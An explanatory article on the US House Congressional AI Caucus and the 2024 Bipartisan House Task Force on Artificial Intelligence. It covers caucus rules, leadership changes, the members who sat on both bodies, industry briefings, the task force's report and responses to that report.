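# The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus

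## What the AI Caucus and the AI Task Force were

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) is a voluntary bipartisan group of members of the US House of Representatives who want their colleagues to know more about artificial intelligence. It dates from 2015. In February 2024, the leaders of the two parties picked 24 House members for the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence to write a report, which the task force delivered on 17 December 2024. Some leaders of the AI Caucus also sat on the task force, and one of them chaired it, so the caucus may have supplied some of the task force's people, habits and ideas. Neither body was a committee or had a formal role in passing bills.

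On that route, a member introduces a bill, and the Speaker of the House refers it to one or more committees of jurisdiction, the standing committees with formal power over its subject. A committee that takes up the bill holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The majority party's leaders then largely decide whether the House votes on it. AI is awkward for this system because jurisdiction over it is split among many committees.

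### Caucuses under House rules

The AI Caucus is a Congressional Member Organization, the House's term for a group of members, often from both parties, with a shared interest. "Caucus" can also mean all of a party's members in the House, as in the Democratic Caucus (the Republicans call theirs the Republican Conference). *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman 2023), from the Congressional Research Service, counts 408 registered Congressional Member Organizations in 2021–22, up from 105 twenty years earlier. Unregistered groups in the House and Senate brought the total to 820.

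To start a caucus, the organisers, at least one of whom must be a House member, write to the Committee on House Administration, which looks after the chamber's internal affairs. The letter includes the group's name, purpose, officers and a staff contact. If the committee approves, it adds the group to a public list. The House does not vote. The registration lasts for one Congress, the two-year term between House elections, and then the officers must apply again.

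Registration gives a caucus few resources. According to Eckman, a caucus may ask to use the House's internal mail, its intranet and a postbox. It gets no office, free postage or website of its own, and it cannot employ anyone. Members may have their personal staff help it and may spend their own money on it, but they may not accept funds, goods or services from private donors to support it. Consistent with the restriction on websites, the AI Caucus's web pages are at an address that includes the name of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and one of its current chairs.

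Since 2015 the House has also allowed "eligible" caucuses, whose members can pool part of their office allowances to pay for staff. Eleven groups had that status in 2021–22. Even these have "no statutory, legislative or oversight authority", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations Handbook* (2023). An ordinary caucus has none either, so it cannot hold a markup or send a bill to the floor. Its members can sponsor bills together, but only as individual members, and the bills go to the same committees as everyone else's.

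Caucuses could once have their own staff and funding. The Democratic Study Group, which liberal and moderate Democrats set up in 1959, had paid staff and an office on Capitol Hill, and mainly produced briefing papers on coming votes. In a 1977 survey that Eckman cites, 37 percent of House members and 66 percent of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on these papers. Critics objected that such groups could spend public money and accept private money in ways that House rules did not allow individual members to. The House began to regulate the groups in 1979 and abolished those with their own staff and funding in 1995. Caucuses must now rely on borrowed aides and invited speakers to inform their colleagues.

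The complaints in Eckman's survey include that caucuses are now too numerous to matter, that they compete with the committees, and that they give special interests a way in. Defenders reply that a caucus can take a coordinated view of a subject that is split among several committees. That is a good argument for AI, but the worry about special interests also has some merit, because a caucus without a budget depends on outsiders for expertise and often for events.

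### The AI Caucus from 2015 to 2023

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded the AI Caucus, though accounts differ on when. The Washington Times (2018) reported that he and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, co-founded it in May 2017. *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, from Delaney's own office, gives the founding year as 2015. An official list supports the earlier date. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015), dated 30 June of that year, includes the AI Caucus with Delaney as its only officer.

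The event of May 2017 was a relaunch, since a new Congress had begun and the old registration had run out. Delaney now had a Republican co-chair, Olson, which made the caucus's leadership bipartisan. The five other members whom Delaney's office named at the time (Jared Polis, Derek Kilmer, Anna Eshoo, André Carson and Debbie Dingell) were all Democrats. Delaney called hearing from researchers and from experts modelling the coming changes "step one". The caucus had already begun such meetings and was about to take part in a briefing that IBM was hosting for Congress.

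Olson later credited himself and Delaney with staying true to the caucus motto, "Educate then Legislate", in a farewell to Delaney titled *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership* and published by the Office of Pete Olson. According to an archived page of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, the two introduced the FUTURE of AI Act of 2017, a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on the economic opportunities and effects of AI. The bill was itself mostly a plan for more education, since its main product would have been advice.

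Delaney then left the House, and the leadership changed hands several times:

| Congress | Leaders of the AI Caucus |
|---|---|
| 114th (2015–16) | John Delaney (Democrat) |
| 115th (2017–18) | Delaney; Pete Olson (Republican) |
| 116th (2019–20) | Jerry McNerney (Democrat); Olson |
| 117th (2021–22) | McNerney; Anthony Gonzalez (Republican). Vice-chairs: Anna Eshoo (Democrat), Michael McCaul (Republican) |
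| 118th (2023–24) | Eshoo; McCaul. Vice-chairs: Don Beyer (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) |

The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations*, the official list for 2019–20, names McNerney, a Californian, beside Olson. The committee's list for the next Congress, *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2021), revised that August, has no entry for the AI Caucus. The caucus may have registered late, because McNerney and Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, were running it during that Congress and enlarged its leadership. They announced Eshoo and McCaul as vice-chairs, along with a project named AI Across America. The caucus planned to hold a series of forums for the project with SeedAI, a nonprofit that works to spread AI training and computing power to more parts of the country.

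The Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2023) shows that Eshoo and McCaul had moved up to co-chairs by 2 March 2023. Eshoo, whose California district lay in Silicon Valley, had been a member since at least the relaunch. Beyer and Obernolte became vice-chairs. In coverage of the new task force a year later, the Gazette Leader's *Rep. Beyer tapped for bipartisan task force on AI* still identified Beyer as a vice-chair, and Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* did the same for Obernolte.

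Just before the task force was formed, the caucus had four leaders, two from each party, and it tended to promote its vice-chairs. It also predated the public excitement about AI. Delaney had registered it more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it had continued after he and three later co-chairs left.

### The task force of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries were setting up a task force on AI. Each leader appointed twelve members. Obernolte, a computer engineer and video game developer by trade, became chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, became co-chair. The equal split was a concession by the Republicans, who, as the majority, would normally take more seats on a committee.

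House members interested in AI could ask to join the caucus, but they needed an appointment from Johnson or Jeffries to sit on the task force. Johnson described the appointees as members with expertise in AI who also represented the relevant committees of jurisdiction. The task force's name alone does not distinguish it from a caucus, because many ordinary caucuses also call themselves task forces. The official list for 2023 includes a Chesapeake Bay Watershed Task Force and a bipartisan one on mental health and substance use.

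Party leaders can create such bodies largely as they please, with or without the other party. In the following Congress, Jeffries set up a commission on AI for Democrats alone, with Lieu as one of three co-chairs. The Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* promised "key roles" to Democrats who had served on the task force. Two leaders chose equal party representation on the 2024 task force, and no rule required them or their successors to repeat it.

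The two leaders asked the task force to examine how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI innovation while "considering guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats. In consultation with the committees of jurisdiction, the members were to produce a comprehensive report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals".

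That wording obscured a difference between the two men who issued it. In the same release, Johnson wanted Congress to "carefully consider what guardrails may be needed", whereas Jeffries thought that "certain guardrails must be put in place to protect the American people". The joint sentence is much closer to Johnson's version, since it required the task force to consider guardrails but not to recommend any. Obernolte went a little further, promising a report on the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed to protect consumers and encourage investment.

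### Mission and mandate compared

The caucus had a looser purpose. On its website, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus says its mission is to "inform policymakers" about the technological, economic and social effects of advances in AI, and to ensure that Americans benefit as much as possible from rapid innovation. It does this by bringing together experts from universities, government and business. Delaney's office described the mission in nearly the same words in 2017. No caucus could achieve the second goal alone, but it could inform policymakers. That work has no end point, because each election brings new members and AI keeps advancing.

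The task force, by contrast, had a mandate it could complete. Its twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats had to agree on a report with recommendations. Unlike attending an expert briefing, writing a joint report required members to take positions, or at least to find wording both sides could sign.

Nothing in the rules that Eckman describes stops a caucus from writing a report or endorsing policies, and some caucuses lobby openly for legislation. The AI Caucus could have published its own recommendations in 2019 or 2023, but nobody in the leadership had asked for them, and no committee chair had any particular reason to read them. The task force could present its recommendations as a response to a request from both leaders, one of whom had great influence over which bills reached the floor. It could also approach the committees with the leaders' instruction to consult them, although the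 announcement did not define "consultation" and left unclear how much weight the committees' views would carry.

Unlike the task force, the caucus could admit members without the leaders' approval, choose its own topics, and take up a subject years before the leadership showed an interest. Most importantly, it could continue from one Congress to the next. Lieu warned at the launch that dealing with AI would not be "an easy or quick or one-time task" for Congress, but the task force he helped lead had one report to write and did not outlast that Congress. The caucus registered again, and the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), updated that February, lists Beyer and Obernolte among its leaders, along with McCaul and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat.

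The task force had no more power over legislation than the caucus. The February 2024 announcement did not authorize it to amend a bill or send one to the floor, so anything it proposed would need a sponsor and a committee, as would a bill from the caucus's leaders. House leaders' claims for the task force had also become slightly more modest by the end. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) mentions guiding principles and forward-looking recommendations in the sentence describing the finished report, but omits the "bipartisan policy proposals" of the original mandate. Johnson thanked Obernolte, Lieu and the other members and said that because of their work "Congress has a better understanding" of AI, which had been roughly the caucus's goal since 2015.

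## Members who sat on both bodies, and a caucus co-chair who did not

Three of the AI Caucus's four leaders served on the task force. Speaker Johnson put Jay Obernolte, the caucus's Republican vice-chair, in charge of it. Jeffries appointed both of the caucus's Democratic leaders, co-chair Anna Eshoo and vice-chair Don Beyer, as ordinary members. Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the task force, belonged to the caucus but held no office in it.

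Michael McCaul of Texas, who was then the caucus's Republican co-chair with Eshoo, did not serve on the task force. He is not among the twelve Republicans on the roster that Speaker Mike Johnson's office published in February 2024.

| Member | AI Caucus in 2024 | Task force in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Eshoo (Democrat) | Co-chair | Member | Out of Congress since January 2025 |
| Michael McCaul (Republican) | Co-chair | None | Caucus leader, leaving the House in January 2027 |
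| Don Beyer (Democrat) | Vice-chair | Member | Caucus co-chair |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Vice-chair | Chair | Caucus leader |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Ordinary member | Co-chair | Co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission |

### The size of the overlap

A full count of the overlap would require a list of the caucus's members in early 2024, which the House does not publish. The Committee on House Administration's April 2024 list covers only officers, and each caucus keeps its own membership list. The law firm DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024), published three days after the launch, says that "many" task force members also belonged to the caucus but names only Obernolte, Lieu, Eshoo and Beyer. The overlap was therefore at least four members and could have been much larger.

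The figures for the caucus's leaders are complete. Johnson and Jeffries picked three of the four for the task force, which had 24 of the House's 435 members, or about 5.5 percent. Random selection would include about 0.2 of the four leaders on average (4 × 24/435), and would include three or more only about once in 1,750 draws.

The same calculation is less reliable for the whole caucus. It had 32 members in February 2023, according to Semafor's *The members of Congress trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, so a random draw would have put about 1.8 of them on the task force on average. The actual overlap was at least four. But the caucus was trying to recruit that year and may have been larger by the time of the appointments. It would have needed about 73 members for a random draw to give an expected overlap of four.

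This arithmetic can only rule out random selection, which nobody supposes the two leaders used. It cannot show whether they chose people because of the caucus.

Caucus rank appears to have had little influence on task force appointments. Johnson passed over the caucus's senior Republican and gave the chair to its junior one, Obernolte. Eshoo, who outranked Obernolte in the caucus, served under him on the task force. Long membership in the caucus did not guarantee a seat either. Of the five Democrats whom John Delaney's office named as members at the 2017 relaunch, four were still in the House in February 2024 (Eshoo, Derek Kilmer, André Carson and Debbie Dingell), but only Eshoo was appointed.

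### Why McCaul may have been absent

When Johnson announced the roster, he gave no reason for leaving McCaul out, so any explanation is a guess. FedScoop asked Johnson and Jeffries for comment on the launch, but neither had replied when it published *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*.

The most plausible guess is that McCaul already had a bigger job as chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He held that post from January 2023 to January 2025, according to The Hill's *Rep. Michael McCaul announces he will not seek reelection to House*, and so was chair for the whole life of the task force. None of the twelve Republicans Johnson appointed was chairing a standing committee at the time. Johnson may have wanted to spare the chairs the work, or he may have thought it odd to seat them on a body instructed to consult their committees. McCaul may also have declined.

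A Republican could lead the caucus without sitting on the task force. This suggests that party leaders did not simply turn the caucus's leadership into the task force and assign it a report.

### What the five members knew about AI

Obernolte had the most technical training. He earned a degree in computer engineering at the California Institute of Technology and began a doctorate in AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, but left when his sideline in video games became a business, as he told the Washington radio station WTOP in *Road to Responsible AI*. His master's degree in AI is dated 1997. No other current member of Congress has an advanced degree in the subject, according to *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS. He became eligible to join the caucus when he entered the House in 2021.

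Lieu had written several AI bills by the time of his appointment. The best known is a 2023 resolution urging Congress to focus on regulating AI. Lieu had an AI system write the text, and his office's *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first federal legislation written that way. The National AI Commission Act, which he introduced with Eshoo and others, would have set up a commission to review the government's approach to AI, advise on whether the country needed a new regulator, and develop a risk-based framework for regulating AI. Johnson and Jeffries later gave a similar job to the task force, whose members included Lieu and Eshoo.

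Lieu was also vice-chair of the Democratic Caucus, a party leadership post under Jeffries that was unrelated to the AI Caucus. He had used the post to lead discussions with AI researchers and executives, so Jeffries could probably have identified him without the AI Caucus. His office's *Rep. Lieu Named 2025 DC "Tech Titan"* (2025) describes him as the highest-ranking House Democrat with a computer science degree.

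Beyer is studying part-time at George Mason University for a master's degree in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. He is doing so partly to inform his work in Congress, according to his office's *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*. He had spent eight years on the House Science Committee and written a bill on transparency for the large "foundation models" that underlie many AI products. With Lieu and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, he had proposed a legal ban on AI launching nuclear weapons on its own. The Gazette Leader noted that, besides his post in the AI Caucus, he was a vice-chair of an AI working group for centrist Democrats and had belonged to a bipartisan group under Johnson's predecessor, Kevin McCarthy.

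Eshoo had been in Congress since the early 1990s, when, as she recalled in Time's *Anna Eshoo*, any mention of AI suggested menace and lost jobs. She said her main focus as caucus co-chair was gathering experts who could help policymakers plan how to regulate AI. McCaul had spent his career on security, and had chaired the Homeland Security Committee for six years before chairing Foreign Affairs. His main work on AI had been as a leader of the caucus, which included sponsoring the CREATE AI Act with the other three.

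### Did the caucus supply them, or did both bodies draw on the same people?

Both party leaders presented their appointees as knowledgeable people from the relevant committees, and the press largely accepted this. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024) credits every member with "some level of AI expertise" and lists Science, Ways and Means, Judiciary and Appropriations among the committees represented. Obernolte later called all 24 members "highly engaged and educated" on AI. Such praise is routine for a new task force, and nobody explained what counted as expertise. Still, a leader who wanted expertise and a range of committees would have had good reason to choose Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer even without the caucus.

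Some independent evidence suggests that committees mattered. Three of Jeffries's twelve appointees sat on the Science Committee, according to *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024), from Valerie Foushee's office. They included Foushee, the senior Democrat on the committee's investigations subcommittee, and Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon.

A better test is whether other groups interested in AI had as large a share of their leaders on the task force as the caucus did. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, set up an AI working group in August 2023. Akin Gump's *House New Democrat Coalition Convenes AI Working Group* (2023) names six leaders: Kilmer, Beyer, Jeff Jackson, Sara Jacobs, Susie Lee and Haley Stevens. Six months later, Jeffries appointed Beyer, Jacobs and Stevens to the task force. That is half the working group's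 leaders, compared with three-quarters of the caucus's, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Jacobs and Stevens may also have been ordinary members of the AI Caucus, which would make the two groups even harder to tell apart.

The simplest explanation is that only a few dozen House members took a serious interest in AI in 2023, and they tended to join the same groups. Obernolte's training long predates the caucus, and Lieu had a senior party post. Beyer belonged to so many AI groups that he would probably have been named to the task force without the caucus. Eshoo is the member the caucus most likely helped, because her public role on AI was largely in the caucus, although she also represented Silicon Valley and had been in the House for three decades.

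The caucus could have affected the task force without affecting who got on it. Obernolte, Eshoo and Beyer had been running a bipartisan AI group together for about a year when they joined the task force, and had co-written a bill. Since the report needed support from both parties, it probably helped that Obernolte, the chair, already knew two of the Democrats well. At the launch Beyer called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation" in a chaotic Congress. Later in 2024 he and Obernolte both told WTOP that the United States should avoid what they saw as the European Union's bureaucratic approach to regulation. They may have reached that view separately, so this doesn't prove that the caucus produced the agreement, but influence through these working relationships is more believable than control over appointments.

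### The caucus's leaders since 2025

Eshoo left Congress in January 2025. By 2026 the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus listed Beyer, McCaul, Obernolte and Doris Matsui as its chairs, but they do not all seem to have had the same rank. Beyer's office calls him a co-chair, while CSIS calls Obernolte a vice-chair in a podcast recorded after the task force had reported. It looks as if Beyer took Eshoo's place, Matsui took Beyer's, and McCaul kept his own, which left no vacancy above Obernolte. Obernolte was apparently not promoted in the caucus after leading the task force.

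Two of the four leaders in 2026, Beyer and Obernolte, had served on the task force, but they took different sides on AI legislation that year. Beyer, Matsui, Lieu and two other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal an executive order by President Trump aimed at stopping states from making their own AI rules. Six of the task force's twelve Democrats sponsored or cosponsored the bill when it was introduced, but no Republican did. Obernolte was working on a draft AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June, Lieu and his fellow chairs of the Democratic commission declined to support that draft. They said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), from Lieu's office. Foushee, who had also served on the task force, signed the statement too.

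McCaul is the only one of the four caucus leaders due to leave Congress in January 2027. He announced in 2025 that he would not run again. CBS News' *Texas Republican Rep. Michael McCaul announces he will not seek reelection* reports that he wants new work in national security and foreign policy.

The others all ran in November 2026. Beyer declared victory at an election-night rally in Alexandria, Leayman (2026) reported in *DEVELOPING* for the local site ALXnow. Matsui, who is 82, had a harder race against a fellow Democrat, Mai Vang, who argued for generational change. Associated Press' *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026) reported Matsui's win a week after the vote. The Daily Bruin's *Incumbent Ted Lieu keeps 36th district House of Representatives seat* (2026) reported on election night that Lieu had also kept his seat.

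Obernolte came closest to losing. His race was the last of California's 52 House races to be settled, and the Associated Press called it for him on 16 November. Miller (2026), in *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, described it as unexpectedly close. He will be one of only four Republicans in the state's delegation. If the caucus follows its habit of promoting vice-chairs, he will replace McCaul as Republican co-chair.

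## From member briefings to the task force's hearings and report

The AI Caucus had been inviting outsiders to explain AI to House members since 2017. House party leaders began doing the same on a larger scale in 2023, and in 2024 they created a task force that spent ten months questioning experts.

### The caucus's briefings

IBM hosted the relaunched caucus's first briefing on 28 June 2017. Delaney spoke to reporters that day alongside David Kenny, head of IBM's AI product Watson, and Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group. According to The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*, Delaney said the caucus was working with industry groups to prepare for changes in the job market.

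Delaney wanted colleagues to have a "balanced perspective" on AI, because in his experience mentioning it made them think of the *Terminator* films. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) notes that the caucus had no clear legislative agenda, which is rare for a caucus. Delaney thought it too early to discuss specific remedies for automation, though he did suggest wage support for jobs that society needs but the market pays badly. But Kenny, who hosted the caucus's first briefing, had already taken a firm position in a recent open letter to Congress, where he dismissed both a tax on robots and a universal basic income as "short term cop-outs" and argued for training people in skills instead.

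The AI Across America forums, planned with SeedAI, were meant to bring in experts from different regions and backgrounds. After an exploratory period, the caucus's leaders would announce "potential outputs". SeedAI is an advocacy group, and its founder, Austin Carson, made its case in the caucus's announcement. He cited a poll SeedAI had commissioned, in which Americans of all political leanings supported federal spending on AI training and research in their communities.

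Carson, a former congressional aide, returned with IBM in March 2023 to give the caucus an AI primer. Axios (2023) reported that the invitation cited "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is". IBM was then lobbying for rules based on risk, under which a chatbot's medical advice would get more scrutiny than its restaurant recommendations. Its head of government affairs, Christopher Padilla, also wanted lawmakers to distinguish IBM's products from consumer products such as ChatGPT, saying the two carried very different risks.

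By then the caucus wanted more members, more aides who understood AI, and education programmes for the rest of Congress, according to Goba (2023), in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*. Its members also gave informal input when AI came up in committees. Obernolte was still spending much of his time telling colleagues that the biggest danger was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". Delaney had said almost exactly the same thing six years earlier. The message may not have spread very far, or ChatGPT may have brought a new audience that needed to hear it.

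### Criticism of who does the teaching

Critics have written more about donations to the caucus's members, and about companies teaching Congress in general, than about who hosted the caucus's events. A 2018 opinion column in The Washington Times listed some of these donations, including $19,200 from Microsoft to Derek Kilmer and $15,200 from Boeing to Debbie Dingell, and raised the question of who stood to gain from AI policy. The donations are weak evidence of influence because both companies want many things from Congress besides AI policy, and the column did not connect any donation to any action by the caucus.

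ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from 2024, makes a stronger case, though it concerns Congress as a whole. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled in a year, to 460 in 2023, and many of their lobbyists spent their time explaining how the technology works. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group concerned with AI's dangers, said that a lobbyist who only answers technical questions builds trust because the member is not being asked to support or oppose a bill. Academics complained that members would rather listen to well-known companies than to more impartial experts. The MIT physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark compared the academics' position to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

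The industry answered that members wanted the help. "They want to be educated," said Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. Companies were also not the only ones briefing members, since MIT had done so too, and the caucus's stated mission includes academics as well as business. But IBM could benefit from teaching the caucus without asking it for anything, and Krovi's point applies especially well to a group that presents itself as educational and has no budget for its own experts.

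### The party leaders' briefings of 2023

In April 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy, a Republican, invited every House member to a briefing by two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry. McCarthy told Fox News (2023) that members of both parties, whatever their committee, could "get more knowledge before we're doing any legislation". Attendees called it an "AI 101 course", according to Goba (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*.

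McCarthy's reasoning was very close to the caucus's motto, "Educate then Legislate", but he seems to have reached it in a different way. He had taken a group of members to MIT more than a year earlier. After learning that MIT taught generals a course on AI and quantum technology, he had the university develop one for members of the House Intelligence Committee and others. He also had a partisan reason to favour learning first. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had just released a framework for regulating AI, and McCarthy mocked him for using a flip phone.

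In mid-May, Ted Lieu and Mike Johnson hosted a dinner at the Capitol for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Sixty House members came. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT and took questions for two and a half hours, according to *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. He had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after Lieu.

Johnson was then vice-chair of the Republican Conference. He became Speaker that autumn after McCarthy was removed, and Axios (2024) reported that he was due to meet Altman again on 11 January 2024. Less than six weeks after that date, he and Jeffries announced the task force, with Lieu as co-chair. Judged by the people involved, the dinner was a closer forerunner of the task force than any caucus briefing, and neither of its hosts was one of the caucus's leaders.

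These events suggest that by 2023 the caucus was no longer the only group teaching House members about AI. Goba credited caucus members with taking the lead through their own briefings, and described the leadership's effort as separate. The leaders could also attract more members, as the dinner alone drew nearly twice as many as had belonged to the caucus that February.

### The National AI Commission bill

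Lieu also wanted something more formal, a National AI Commission. He told Goba in February 2023 that members would take that step "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about". Four months later, he introduced the bill with Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo. Eshoo endorsed it as co-chair of the AI Caucus in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). The bill went to the Science Committee and never became law.

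The text of U.S. Congress' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) allows a fairly exact comparison with what the House leaders created eight months later:

| | Proposed commission | Task force |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 people with backgrounds in computing, civil society, industry and labour, or government | 24 House members |
| Party balance | 10 appointees from each party | 12 from each party |
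| Appointed by | The President and the party leaders of both chambers | The Speaker and the House Democratic leader |
| Reports | Interim, final and follow-up, over about two years | One, after ten months |
| Main task | Recommend a binding regulatory framework | Recommend principles and policies |

Like the commission in Lieu's bill, the task force was split evenly between the parties and appointed by their leaders. Congress often sets up commissions this way, so these similarities are poor evidence that Johnson and Jeffries copied the bill. The differences matter more. Lieu's commission would have had outside experts study AI and recommend action to Congress, whereas the task force had members study it themselves, which is closer to what the caucus had been doing since 2017. The task force also dropped the bill's demand for a binding framework.

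### How the task force worked

The task force first met privately in Johnson's office. Obernolte told Fox News that some later sessions would also be private, so that members would feel able to ask questions that "might expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". He planned to collect the members' concerns, sort them into broad subjects, and hold one or two hearings on each.

At the task force's first meeting, members discussed deepfakes in elections, biased systems and intellectual property. They also debated whether the country needed a broad new licensing scheme or should give existing regulators more power. TIME had interviewed eight of the members before the meeting for *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*, and all eight were worried about election deepfakes. They disagreed about more distant dangers. Don Beyer and Scott Franklin, a Florida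 Republican, wanted to spend some time on the risk that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was too high to ignore. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, thought that attention to this risk was distracting Congress from harms AI was already causing.

Not all members were new to AI. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, had programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, in the 1990s. He thought the main benefit of the task force was that it brought members of different committees together. He had once counted seven committees that claimed some part of information technology. "Which means we have no committees," he said, because none had staff working on it full time. The task force's 24 members came from 20 House committees, so they could at least discuss the whole subject together.

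By the end of 2024 the task force had held 25 hearings and roundtables, and had heard from more than 100 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That is far more than a caucus could expect of its members, who can skip any briefing. Hearing from so many experts also reduced the dependence on a few hosts, although we cannot tell from the number of experts whose advice the members took.

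Obernolte ran the sessions informally. He dropped the usual House committee custom of having members ask questions in order of seniority, with the two parties taking turns. The New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is well to his left, described the result as "a pretty collaborative environment". Beyer said that Obernolte wanted a comfortable atmosphere free of politics and had hosted the members for dinner, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*. This approach resembles a good caucus briefing more than a congressional hearing. Obernolte may have learned some of it as a leader of the caucus, but neither Ocasio-Cortez nor Beyer made that connection.

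### What the task force wrote

The task force report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, which cover subjects including national security, government use of AI, farming and health care. The members also endorsed more than a dozen existing bills. The acknowledgments list House leaders, committees and staff, but not the AI Caucus.

The report opens with seven principles, under which Congress should check whether a problem with AI is new, promote innovation, protect people from harm, put AI to use in government, rely on the existing regulator in each sector, move incrementally, and keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

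The principle on regulators settled the question that members had debated at their first meeting. Obernolte explained the reasoning at a February 2025 event described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*. He argued that a system that would be unacceptably risky in a medical device might be harmless in a video game, and that the agency that already oversees medical devices is best placed to tell the difference. IBM's lobbyists had offered Congress a similar comparison two years earlier, but he may not have taken it from them, since sorting uses of AI by risk is a common idea that also appears in the European Union's AI law.

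The incremental principle reads most like the work of people who were still learning. If Congress does not yet understand where AI is going, it makes sense to pass narrow laws and revise them rather than pass one big law that may soon be out of date. An appendix lists areas the members left for future study, including competition policy. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, said at the same event that "the more questions we asked, the more questions we had". In a statement published by the Office of Hakeem Jeffries on the day of the report, Lieu said that AI was changing so fast that "we don't know what we don't know", and that the report was "only the first step".

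### Was a first step enough?

Three days after the report appeared, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses from experts and advocacy groups. Most praised at least part of the report. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the report a practical blueprint. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger safety rules, welcomed its support for AI standards, evaluations and research.

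The critics mostly complained that the members had described problems without doing enough about them. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said the report made "few meaningful policy recommendations" on the harms it described and heavily favoured adopting AI quickly. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected that the approach would deal with harms only after they happened. Its head of technology policy, Amina Fazlullah, wanted developers to build in safety from the start and warned that Congress had also waited to act on social media.

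Lieu's description of a first step answers some of this, since it is reasonable to delay a rule when nobody knows yet how a technology will behave. It is a weaker answer where members had the facts and disagreed about what to do, as they did on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked much of the report but said it "completely punts" on this question. Castro, who also favours a single national standard, thought the same discussion highlighted the benefits of having one. Since the two want the same policy but disagree about whether the report supports it, the report probably avoided a decision.

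Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, objected to the suggestion that Congress wait for the courts to decide whether copyright law allows companies to train AI on other people's work. She argued that lawsuits could take years, and that by then an industry would have grown up around the practice. More briefings would not have resolved the disagreement, because publishers and AI companies have opposing interests.

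A broader objection to the "educate first" approach, which applies equally to the caucus and the task force, is that members can always learn more, so education can become a reason never to legislate. The lobbyists and lawmakers the Associated Press interviewed in 2024 had pointed to the lack of AI regulation as a sign that the industry's teaching was working. In his response to the report, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that both chambers had now studied AI and that it was time to act.

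### After the report

In February 2025, Obernolte and Bera both said they hoped the task force would become a select committee, a temporary House committee for a particular subject. Obernolte had been surprised by how many committees AI touched, and thought they needed "a nucleus" to get them moving. Bera said members of both parties unanimously shared this hope. That May, Beyer called the report "a great running start" for legislation, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). But the next official group to meet was Jeffries's commission for Democrats, which was about to hold its first session with him in January 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026).

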